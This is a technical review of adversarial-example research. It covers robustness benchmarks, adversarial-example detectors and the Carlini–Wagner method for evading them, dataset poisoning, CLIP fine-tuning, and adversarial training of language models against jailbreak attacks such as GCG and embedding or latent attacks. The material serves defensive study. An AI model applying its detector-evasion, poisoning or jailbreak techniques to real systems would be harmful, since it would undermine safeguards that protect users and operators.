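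The leaderboard also flags evaluations that may be unreliable, for instance when Square Attack beats the gradient attacks. On CIFAR-10, the flag appears on the two entries with the largest corrections. The robust accuracy of one fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under examples transferred from the model it was built on, and that of the other fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, mainly through restarts of Square Attack. The leaderboard did not flag smaller errors. MeanSparse has no flag on the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, where it would have ranked first with 44.78%. An adapted attack lowered it to 42.25%, just below the current leader's 42.66%.

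Pan and Yao object that the ranking doesn't show which training method is better. Entries differ in architecture, training time and data, and the top CIFAR-10 model used 300 million synthetic images. Their benchmark holds these conditions constant but covers only fast training methods. The objection matters less to someone who wants the most robust model available.

Scionis and colleagues criticise ranking models at only one radius. They ranked models at a range of radii and found that, on CIFAR-10 with a limit on Euclidean length, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet with the maximum-norm limit, all ten moved by at least two. Some movement is unavoidable because the ranking near radius zero depends on clean accuracy. They found that only one pair of models changed places at radii above the standard maximum-norm radius.

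Their alternative uses attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image. Sorting the images by the size of that change gives the whole accuracy curve from one evaluation. They also choose attacks to fit a fixed compute budget, and measure how close the chosen set comes to the best result from their full collection. At the standard Euclidean radii, their largest set lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack across 13 models that they hadn't used to choose the attacks. At the standard maximum-norm radii, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points.

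This measures the gap to the best attack in the collection, which may be far from the true worst case. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the collection can't faithfully test defences that mask their gradients, because it contains only gradient attacks.

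## Using adversarial examples to build detectors, training data and features

An evaluation needs the strongest attack available, but researchers also use adversarial examples to train detectors, add variety to training data, study the features networks rely on, and spoil a dataset for anyone who trains on it. These uses may not require an image change close to the worst case, so the attack strength needed has to be considered separately for each.

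### Training a network to spot adversarial inputs

A detector flags an attacked image so that the system can reject it or ask a person to look, which seems easier than classifying the image correctly. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, built one in three stages:

1. Train a classifier as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Attack every training image, which gives a dataset of clean images and their altered copies.
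3. Attach a small network to a middle layer of the classifier and train it to output the probability that an input is adversarial.

The altered copies came from FGSM, ten steps of the basic iterative method, or DeepFool. The CIFAR-10 test for each detector used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The detectors were more than 80% accurate on every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate on those that cut it below 10%. Changes that people can't see are therefore regular enough for a network to recognise.

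Grosse and colleagues, in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), instead gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial inputs. They trained the classifier on examples from FGSM and from JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell clean images from attacked ones.

### Recognising an attack that was not in the training data

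On CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained on the basic iterative method also recognised FGSM examples, but a detector trained on FGSM did badly on iterative ones. A difference in radius could explain this without any effect from the number of steps, so the result does not by itself justify training on the stronger attack. Each attack used the smallest radius that brought the classifier below 30% accuracy, and FGSM, the weaker attack, probably needed a larger one. In a separate test that changed only the radius, detectors trained at a large radius did badly at a small one, while those trained at a small radius worked reasonably well at a large one.

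On ten classes of ImageNet, the asymmetry almost disappeared. The table gives the detectors' accuracy:

| Detector trained on | FGSM | Basic iterative method | DeepFool (Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 61% |
| Basic iterative method | 88% | 87% | 66% |
| DeepFool (Euclidean) | 84% | 81% | 85% |

A detector trained on FGSM scores three points lower on the iterative attack than one trained on that attack, and the gap is one point when the two attacks are swapped. The standard error is about one point, with 500 test images and an attacked copy of each. Scores fall much further when the test attack measures distance differently from the training attack.

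Detectors also transferred fairly well between FGSM and PGD in other experiments. In *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021), a detector trained on seven-step PGD was 99.8% accurate on FGSM at every strength tested. The FGSM-trained detector also separated PGD examples from clean images, but at the weakest PGD setting it gave the attacked images probabilities below 0.5 of being adversarial, so it missed them. A threshold of 0.001 would have caught them with over 99% accuracy, but a defender would need examples of the new attack to choose that threshold.

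*Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) reports the same for EEG recordings. Detectors trained on FGSM still recognised PGD examples well, but many did much worse on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change. Many also did worse than guessing on FGSM examples computed on a different network. For those detectors, the network used to compute the examples mattered more than the choice between FGSM and PGD.

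*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018) reports that a detector trained on strong attacks works well on weak ones. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Gong and colleagues found that their detector was sensitive to the training radius, especially when tested at a smaller one. Their FGSM-trained detector also failed to recognise JSMA examples. Someone training a detector should therefore vary the radius and the kind of attack before adding more attack steps.

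### Carlini and Wagner's re-test of ten detectors

In all these tests, the attacker ignores the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers, first with an attacker who doesn't know about the detector and then with one who does. Their attack has no fixed radius. For a target class t, it minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} z_i - z_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

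where z are the classifier's scores, c balances the two terms and κ sets how confidently the classifier should choose the wrong class.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images.

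A stronger attack isn't always harder to detect. One detector runs the classifier many times with random units switched off and flags images for which the outputs vary. On MNIST, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples but 75% of Carlini–Wagner examples. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of Carlini–Wagner examples.

Training detectors on the stronger attack helped only partly. When Carlini and Wagner trained the detectors of Grosse and Gong this way, the detectors caught about 98% of new adversarial examples on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they caught 70% but also wrongly flagged 40% of clean images.

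To evade a separate detector such as Gong's, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into one function with an additional class. The score of that class is

$$G_{N+1}(x) = \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\,\max_j z_j(x)$$

where Z_D is positive when the detector considers the image adversarial. If the classifier's scores are 5, 3 and 1 and Z_D is 0.2, the additional class scores 6 and wins, so the image is caught. If Z_D is −0.2, it scores 4 and loses. An attack that makes the merged function choose the target class therefore fools the classifier and the detector together.

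This worked on every image against Gong's detector on MNIST, and the average length of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Evading the detector of Metzen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 took a 34% longer change, but the images were still indistinguishable from the originals. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can train a copy of the defended model on other data, and examples made on such a copy succeeded 98% of the time against Grosse's design. Training the MNIST detectors on the strong attack did not protect them against an attacker who took the detector into account.

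Metzen and colleagues had anticipated this problem and described an attack on both networks, which takes steps of

$$\alpha\Big[(1-\sigma)\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{cls}}) + \sigma\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{det}})\Big]$$

J_cls is the classifier's loss and J_det is the detector's. With σ = 0.3, a colour value moves by α when the gradients of the two losses agree in sign, and by 0.4α in the direction of the classifier's gradient when they disagree. At a radius of 1/255, this attack brought an ordinary detector's accuracy close to chance while keeping the classifier's below 30%. A detector trained on fresh examples of the attack, with random values of σ, kept more than 70% accuracy at every σ.

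This is adversarial training applied to a detector, so a weak inner attack could again make the detector's errors harder to find without removing them. Metzen and colleagues did not compare one-step and multi-step versions of this training, and they tested the detector only on the kind of attack used to train it.

### AdvProp and clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, found a way to raise it instead. Their method, AdvProp, treats adversarial images as additional training data and adds up the losses on clean and attacked images. To avoid the batch-normalisation problem that Xie and Yuille had found in mixed training, AdvProp keeps a main set of statistics for clean images and an auxiliary set for attacked ones:

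1. Attack a batch of clean images, using the network with its auxiliary statistics.
2. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main statistics and on the attacked images with the auxiliary ones.
3. Update the shared weights on the sum of the two losses.
4. After training, discard the auxiliary statistics.

AdvProp's default attack was five-step PGD with a radius of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255. The experiments used EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. On ImageNet, AdvProp raised B7's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gains were larger on unusual images. Accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on images with their textures replaced.

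Separate statistics matter most when the network is small or less suited to mixed training. With shared statistics, B0 scored 0.9 points lower than with AdvProp, and B7 scored 0.1 points lower. In the older ResNet-50, mixed training with shared statistics lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4.

Xie and colleagues also varied the strength of the attack. The table gives clean ImageNet accuracy for four of the eight networks:

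| Training attack | B0 | B3 | B5 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 81.7% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| 1 step, radius 1/255 | 77.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| 3 steps, radius 2/255 | 77.4% | 81.9% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| 4 steps, radius 3/255 | 77.3% | 81.9% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| 5 steps, radius 4/255 | 77.1% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

The smallest network does best with the weakest attack, and the largest does best with the strongest. Training the smallest network with the strongest attack leaves it slightly worse than ordinary training does. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial examples. B7 gained another tenth of a point when the attack used seven steps at radius 6/255.

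These differences are small. With 50,000 validation images, the standard error of a single accuracy figure of 85% is about 0.16 points, so the 0.2-point range for B7 is weak evidence, while the half-point range for B0 is more convincing.

The comparison also changes the radius and the number of steps together, so it can't show the effect of more steps at a fixed radius. At a radius of 1/255, the loss is often close to linear, so a single step may come close to the worst case. The attack in the second row may be weak only because its radius is small.

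The strength of the attack makes little difference in these results. A one-step attack with radius 1/255 raises B7's accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 0.7 for the default five-step attack, and helps B5 as much as the default does. The one-step attack needs three passes per batch (one for the attack, one for the clean images and one for the adversarial images), while the five-step attack needs seven. Removing either the random start or the limit on perturbation size from the default attack changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points in the three networks tested.

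Saving compute matters because AdvProp needs long training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that accuracy fell to 66.8% when the five-step version was trained for only 15 epochs to stay within a fixed budget. The paper therefore focuses on reducing the computation used for adversarial examples.

### Datasets of non-robust features

Adversarial examples can also serve as a scientific instrument. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change can reverse. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if

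$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but an adversary can make it misleading by slightly altering the image. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether a network can learn from such features alone, using a dataset in which almost nothing else predicts the label. Each image, such as a dog, was assigned another class at random, such as cat, and altered until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. It was then labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog and think the label was wrong.

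A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". A network that relied on the visible content would then consistently give the wrong answer, yet the new network still reached 43.7%. The cat-like changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

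The inner attack was PGD with a radius of 0.5 and 100 steps of Euclidean length 0.1. The total step length was 20 times the radius, so the search had ample room to refine the change. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) uses 1,000 steps for its non-robust images, or 10,000 when the search starts from noise. No published comparison seems to replace PGD with FGSM while keeping everything else the same.

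Fooling the source network is not enough to make an adversarial example useful for training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026) repeated an experiment with adversarial examples made not to transfer to other copies of the network, and training on them did not produce a useful classifier. They call such examples bugs because they exploit a blind spot of one set of weights.

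To measure where an example lies between a bug and a feature, they train four more copies of the network from different random weights and average their outputs. The measure is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{\text{distance between the averaged outputs for } x \text{ and } x_{\text{adv}}}{\text{typical distance between clean images of the two classes}}$$

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. A value near 0 means the other copies hardly respond to the change, and a value of 1 means they respond as strongly as they do to the difference between real images of the two classes.

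With 100-step PGD on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, many examples at small radii were bugs, while at larger radii most used features of the data. In an adversarially trained network, the attack needed a radius of about 32/255 to manipulate those features. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes also separate bugs from examples that use features. Ordinary PGD examples at radius 16/255 kept their target class 95.1% of the time after these alterations, compared with 3.9% for non-transferable examples, which usually went back to the correct class.

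Crawford and colleagues varied the radius but kept the number of steps at 100, so their results don't show how well FGSM would work. A single targeted step would fail on more images, which would then have wrong labels and no added features to match them. But FGSM examples sometimes transfer better than iterative ones, which suggests that the successful ones may contain many features that other networks also use. An experimenter could check this with little computation by testing the altered images on an independently trained network before using them.

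### Building a dataset from a robust model

Ilyas and colleagues also reversed the procedure to keep only robust features. Let g(x) be the list of features in a network's last hidden layer. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated image and changed it over 1,000 steps to minimise

$$\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

They gave the result x_r the label of x and trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. If g comes from a robust network, the new images should contain mainly the features that this network uses. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, with attacks limited by Euclidean length:

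| Training | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images built from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

The last two rows use the same construction with different source networks, so the robustness comes from the source, which Ilyas and colleagues had trained with seven-step PGD. The 48% figure held when they tested it with up to 2,500 attack steps.

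The robustness doesn't extend to much larger changes. In Crawford and colleagues' reproduction, a network trained on the robust images had 2.0% accuracy at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Changes within that radius can reach 1.74 in Euclidean length, more than three times the larger radius in the table. They also found that the supposedly robust images still contain non-robust features.

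A robust source model is a poor choice for making the mislabelled datasets, because small input changes rarely alter its predictions. With a PGD-trained source, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 25.2% for random targets and from 43.7% to 5.8% for fixed ones. Yet *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) finds that adversarial examples made during adversarial training contain non-robust features. That experiment relabels the examples with the network's wrong predictions and continues training from the same checkpoint, so the network has already learned the classes. Non-robust features could be present in both experiments but too weak for a new network to learn the classes from scratch.

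### If FGSM had trained the source

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with an FGSM-trained source. Before a collapse, such a network can be nearly as robust as a PGD-trained one, as in the comparison that Cevher reports. The earlier results therefore suggest that a new network would gain some robustness from training on images built to match the source's features, but would learn little from changes aimed at fooling the source.

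After a collapse, small changes to the input can again alter the network's answers. Matching the collapsed network's features would probably give good clean accuracy and almost no robustness, as matching a normally trained network's features does. The results could be even worse, because Wei and colleagues found that collapsed networks rely much less on features that several classes share.

The outcome for the mislabelled datasets would depend on the attack. PGD can still fool a collapsed network, though perhaps through bugs that no other network shares. FGSM would mostly produce harmless changes, as the transfer tests of Mądry and colleagues suggest, so many images would be labelled "cat" even though no network would classify them as cats.

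Choosing the source model by clean accuracy or FGSM accuracy makes this mistake easy, because both tend to rise during a collapse. Testing the model with a multi-step attack before building the dataset would prevent it.

### Transfer learning from adversarially trained models

In transfer learning, a network trains on a large dataset, and then all or part of it trains again on a new task. Salman and colleagues, in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), compared adversarially trained ImageNet models with ordinary ones as starting points. The robust models matched or beat the ordinary ones on 12 classification tasks, on object detection and on outlining objects, despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. This comparison of robust and ordinary training doesn't show how strong the inner attack has to be.

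Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019) compared FGSM with PGD in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*. They trained ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-100 with ordinary images, FGSM examples or seven-step PGD examples, at a radius of about 8/255. They then retrained the networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with examples made on another network.

With only the last layer retrained, accuracy on transferred FGSM examples was 33.5% with the ordinary source, 46.3% with the FGSM source and about 62% with the PGD source. Clean accuracy fell in the same order, from 73.1% to 69.0% to 64.9%. So features from the stronger training attack kept more robustness against transferred examples but gave lower accuracy on clean images.

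That seems to conflict with Salman and colleagues' finding, but the datasets, networks and retraining methods all differ. A result from one small pair of datasets can't overturn results on many tasks, but it does show that robust features don't always improve clean accuracy on a new task.

Retraining the whole network on clean images removed most of the benefit of the FGSM source. Accuracy on transferred FGSM examples was 37.9%, compared with 35.0% for the ordinary source, and PGD aimed directly at the network reduced accuracy to 0.0%. The second stage also needs adversarial training to keep robustness against direct attacks. PGD training on CIFAR-10 alone gave 36.1% accuracy under direct PGD, and using PGD in both stages raised this by 5.2 points. FGSM training on CIFAR-10 alone gave 13.5%, but using FGSM in both stages and retraining the whole network gave 1.5%.

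These results favour PGD, but the FGSM-trained source network may already have collapsed. The two FGSM-trained networks that Davchev and colleagues trained directly on CIFAR-10 had only 13.5% and 0.2% accuracy under PGD. The second was also more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, a sign of label leaking. A fairer test would use a source trained with a one-step attack that is still robust to PGD. Such a source might transfer as well as a PGD-trained one at radii of 2/255 to 4/255, where Wong and colleagues obtained robust ImageNet models from one-step training.

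### Poisoned and protected datasets

A poisoned dataset contains changes meant to make any network trained on it work badly. Someone might add them as sabotage, or to stop others from training on their photographs. The images must look normal and keep their correct labels, or a person checking the data would notice.

The fixed-target dataset of Ilyas and colleagues becomes this kind of poison if its images get their original labels back. They altered an image of a dog until a network classified it as a frog, and labelled it "frog". A poisoner would label the same altered image "dog". A network trained on such images would learn to associate frog-like patterns with the label "dog", and might then classify a real frog as a dog.

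Their published results show how much damage this would do. Every class in their dataset moved to the next name in the list, so restoring the correct labels only renames the ten answers. The learning problem is otherwise identical. The poisoned network gives the correct answer exactly when the original network gave the *next* class. Ilyas and colleagues measured how often that happened:

| Source used to alter the images | Original network answers with the true class | Original network answers with the next class (= accuracy after poisoning) |
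|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| PGD-trained network | 5.8% | 65.5% |

If the poisoner altered every training image, a poison made on an ordinary network would reduce clean accuracy from 95.3% to about 16%, while one made on a robust network would reduce it to about 65%.

This shows that 100 steps are enough at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, but not that they are necessary, because Ilyas and colleagues did not vary the number. A poison only has to contain a pattern that a network will use rather than the visible content, and that pattern may not need to produce a high loss on the source. FGSM might even have an advantage because its changes are regular, and label leaking shows that networks can easily learn a class from them.

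Adversarial training is a natural countermeasure because it discourages a network from relying on patterns that a small change can reverse. The inner attack would need to be strong enough to reverse the poisoner's patterns. Otherwise, the network might keep relying on them while appearing robust.

### Which uses need a near-worst-case example

How strong the attack needs to be depends on whether someone will later search for the finished system's mistakes. Attackers who know about a detector will do this, so the detector needs examples close to the worst case for the detector and classifier together. A detector for accidental or unsophisticated attacks can train on FGSM examples if the training data covers the perturbation radii and kinds of attack it will encounter.

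A source model for robust features must also withstand a search for adversarial examples, because the features taken from it depend on how robust it is. Multi-step adversarial training is the safer way to produce such a model, but a one-step method is acceptable if the chosen checkpoint resists a strong PGD attack. Feature matching, which comes later, is an ordinary optimisation that needs enough steps to converge.

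AdvProp needs only a useful perturbation, so one step at 1/255 is a sensible starting point for any network size, and a stronger attack is worth trying on large networks. Mislabelled datasets and poisons need perturbations that other networks learn from, and a higher loss on the source network doesn't guarantee this. The best way to choose the number of attack steps for these two uses is to train a new network on a small batch of candidates from each attack and measure its accuracy on clean images.

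## Inner attacks in training vision-language and language models

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments started from random weights and trained for many epochs. Training large language and vision-language models that way on adversarial examples takes too much compute, so researchers usually fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further. Each step of the inner attack requires a pass through hundreds of millions or billions of weights. Fine-tuning is also short, so the model sees few adversarial examples, which is a reason to make each one stronger. Text adds another difficulty because words are discrete, so an attack can't change a word by 8/255 as it can a pixel value.

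### Fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder

CLIP is a model with an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. Its developers trained it on 400 million image-text pairs so that an image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its caption's. To classify a picture, CLIP encodes a caption such as "A photo of a dog" for every class and picks the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those classes.

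*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), the starting point for most later work. TeCoA treats the similarities as class scores and trains only the image encoder:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log\frac{e^{s_{y_i}}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad s_k = \cos\big(\phi(x_i+\delta),\,\psi(t_k)\big)$$

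Here t_k is the caption for class k. The original inner attack was PGD with two steps at radius 1/255, and training ran for ten epochs. Robustness rose by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses in this loss. It uses only the captions of the training classes, so it can distort the embeddings of everything else. It also ignores the length of an embedding, which larger models built on CLIP do use. Their alternative, FARE, needs no labels or captions. It keeps the embedding of the attacked image close to the one that the original CLIP gave the clean image:

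$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x_i+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Plain FGSM can't perturb the image at the start of FARE training. Before the first weight update, φ and φ_orig are the same network, so the loss at the clean image is zero, its minimum, and its gradient is also zero. A random start provides a nonzero gradient, but the loss is bowl-shaped near the image, so a single linear approximation is a poor guide to its highest point. The case for using several steps is therefore stronger for FARE than for TeCoA, at least early in training.

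Schlarmann and colleagues used ten PGD steps of 1/255 and trained for two epochs on ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute of CLIP's original training. They also retrained TeCoA with the same settings. The table gives average accuracy on 13 zero-shot datasets, under the two AutoAttack components that follow gradients with an automatic step size:

| Encoder and training radius | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
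|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

At the same training radius, FARE keeps about seven more points of clean accuracy than TeCoA. Their robustness is similar, except that the FARE version trained at 2/255 falls behind TeCoA when the attack is twice as large. The tests left out Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, so they could miss gradient masking.

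Weak attacks can overstate the robustness of vision-language models as much as they do for small classifiers. OpenFlamingo, a captioning model, uses CLIP's image encoder. With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, its caption score was 67.9 under an older attack at 2/255, not far below its clean score of 74.1. A staged set of attacks lowered the score to 30.4 and ran about eight times faster on average, because it used slow, high-precision computation only for images on which the fast attacks had failed.

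The number of attack steps also matters. One test measured whether an altered picture could force LLaVA, another model built on CLIP, to output an exact sentence. At radius 2/255, the attack on the undefended version succeeded 59.3% of the time with 500 steps and every time with 10,000. With encoders trained at radius 4/255, the 10,000-step attack never succeeded in 150 attempts at either 2/255 or 4/255.

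### Two steps or ten for an image encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues chose ten steps by argument. Two or three steps are enough when a robust ImageNet classifier trains for 300 epochs, they write, but a short fine-tuning run might need more steps to compensate. They did not vary the number of steps with everything else fixed. The nearest thing to a test is their comparison with the original TeCoA model, using a smaller CLIP encoder and a training radius of 1/255:

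| TeCoA training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 1/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps, 10 epochs | 54.6% | 35.8% | 50.3% | 38.2% |
| 10 steps, 2 epochs | 70.3% | 53.2% | 53.1% | 38.2% |

The two-step and ten-step runs both use 20 attack passes per image. Including weight updates, the two-step run takes 30 passes and the ten-step run takes 22. The ten-step run looks much better on ImageNet, but its clean accuracy rose almost as much as its robust accuracy. A stronger inner attack normally lowers clean accuracy, so the other differences in the training settings probably explain most of the gain. Robustness is identical on the other datasets. Two steps may well be enough at such a small radius.

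More recent work hasn't settled the question. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) trains with two steps at a radius of 1/255 and with ten steps at 2/255, and tests with 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. Because the radius and the number of steps change together, comparing the two settings can't isolate the effect of either one.

An inner attack on CLIP can also have a weakness that more steps won't fix. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), adversarial images made against a single caption template often overfit to its wording, so they work against "A photo of a dog" but fail against "An image of a dog". The paper's remedy is to attack the average embedding of several richer descriptions of the class. Extra steps against one template could make the overfitting worse, as they do when an attack transfers from one network to another.

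TeCoA and FARE leave the text encoder unprotected. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trains that encoder with a similar loss, but the attacker has to change text instead of images.

### Continuous attacks on word embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt, with no small, continuous steps between them. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on adversarial text found by searching this space, and the search takes up nearly all of its compute.

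The model's first operation, however, replaces each token with an embedding, a vector whose entries can change by any amount. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, run the inner attack on these vectors. Let e be the embeddings of a harmful request, ŷ a harmful answer and y a refusal. The attack adds a change δᵢ to the embedding of token i, and the allowed region is a separate ball around each token:

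$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every token } i$$

The radius is a fraction of the average embedding length, 0.05 in the case of Llama 2. Each step makes the harmful answer more likely:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid e+\delta^{t})\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π shortens any perturbation δᵢ that has left its ball. One step of size ε gives a version of FGSM, and the ten smaller steps that Xhonneux and colleagues normally use give a version of PGD. The resulting vectors usually match no real token, so nobody could type the attack into a prompt, and it is used only for training.

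A signed step maximizes a linear loss within a cube, but generally not within a Euclidean ball. For the earlier gradient of (2, −1, 0.5) and a Euclidean radius of 0.1, the signed step, shortened to fit the ball, raises a linear loss by 0.202, while a step along the gradient raises it by 0.229. When the gradient has thousands of normally distributed components, the signed step achieves about 80% of the maximum increase. Repeating it doesn't help if the loss is linear, because every step has the same signs.

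The method, called CAT, then updates the weights to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid e+\delta) + \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid e+\delta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Training on the first average makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under attack. The second average covers ordinary requests x with good answers y, since without it the model could do well on the objective by refusing everything. A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary data and instead penalises departures from the original model's preferences.

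### Latent adversarial training

The attack can also change the activations deeper inside the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, do this because deeper layers represent more abstract features, so a small change there might stand for many different wordings. They attack the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to. Write h for that state. The attack looks for a change δ, with Euclidean length at most ε, that minimises

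$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid h+\delta) - \log\big(1-p_\theta(y \mid h+\delta)\big)$$

In its basic form, the PGD update is

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta^{t} - \alpha\,\nabla_\delta L_{\text{attack}}\big)$$

The weight update uses the same loss with y and ŷ exchanged, plus a term for ordinary requests. The attack alters only the prompt's positions, since changing the answer's positions would interfere with the text the model is learning to produce. In the main experiments, the attack acts on four layers at once, each with its own radius.

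Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with an embedding attack when training the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Across six tests, the highest success rate of any attack was 48.8% on the original model, 14.3% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after the combined adversarial training. The aim of the inner attack mattered as well as its strength. When the attack only pushed the model away from refusing, without steering it towards a harmful answer, the trained model did much worse in two of the tests.

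### Compute compared with searched text

Xhonneux and colleagues counted the passes that each method needs:

| | R2D2 (searched text) | CAT (embeddings) | CAPO (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward / backward passes per adversarial example | 2,565 / 5 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Seconds per weight update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

R2D2's search has five steps, but each one tries about 500 candidate texts. R2D2 therefore needs 128.5 times as many passes through the model per example as a ten-step embedding attack. The gap in running time is even larger, partly because R2D2's batches are four times the size.

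Pass counts overstate how much compute is saved in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues report that R2D2 used 6,558 times as many passes as ordinary refusal training, while their own method used 9 times as many, a ratio of over 700. In GPU hours, the ratio was only about 36. Most passes in a text search are forward passes, which take less computation than backward passes and can run in parallel.

*MixAT* (2025) combines the two kinds of attack by adding some text attacks to continuous training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT's run time as comparable to CAT's. That paper also cites Fu and colleagues (2025), who found in theory and in practice that training on short adversarial suffixes protects against quadratically longer ones. So even when attacks are found by searching over text, those used in training may not need to be as long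 as those used in testing.

### Varying the number and size of inner steps

The ten attack steps still account for most of the compute in continuous training. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore trained Gemma, a model with 2 billion weights, using CAPO with a single attack step and with no attack. The success rates below are for GCG, the text search that R2D2 uses, on 40 harmful requests. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

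| Gemma 2B | GCG success | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.0% | 38.9% | 41.5% |
| CAPO, no attack | 67.5% | 38.8% | 52.2% |
| CAPO, 1 step | 7.5% | 36.4% | 36.5% |
| CAPO, 10 steps | 17.5% | 37.5% | 37.1% |

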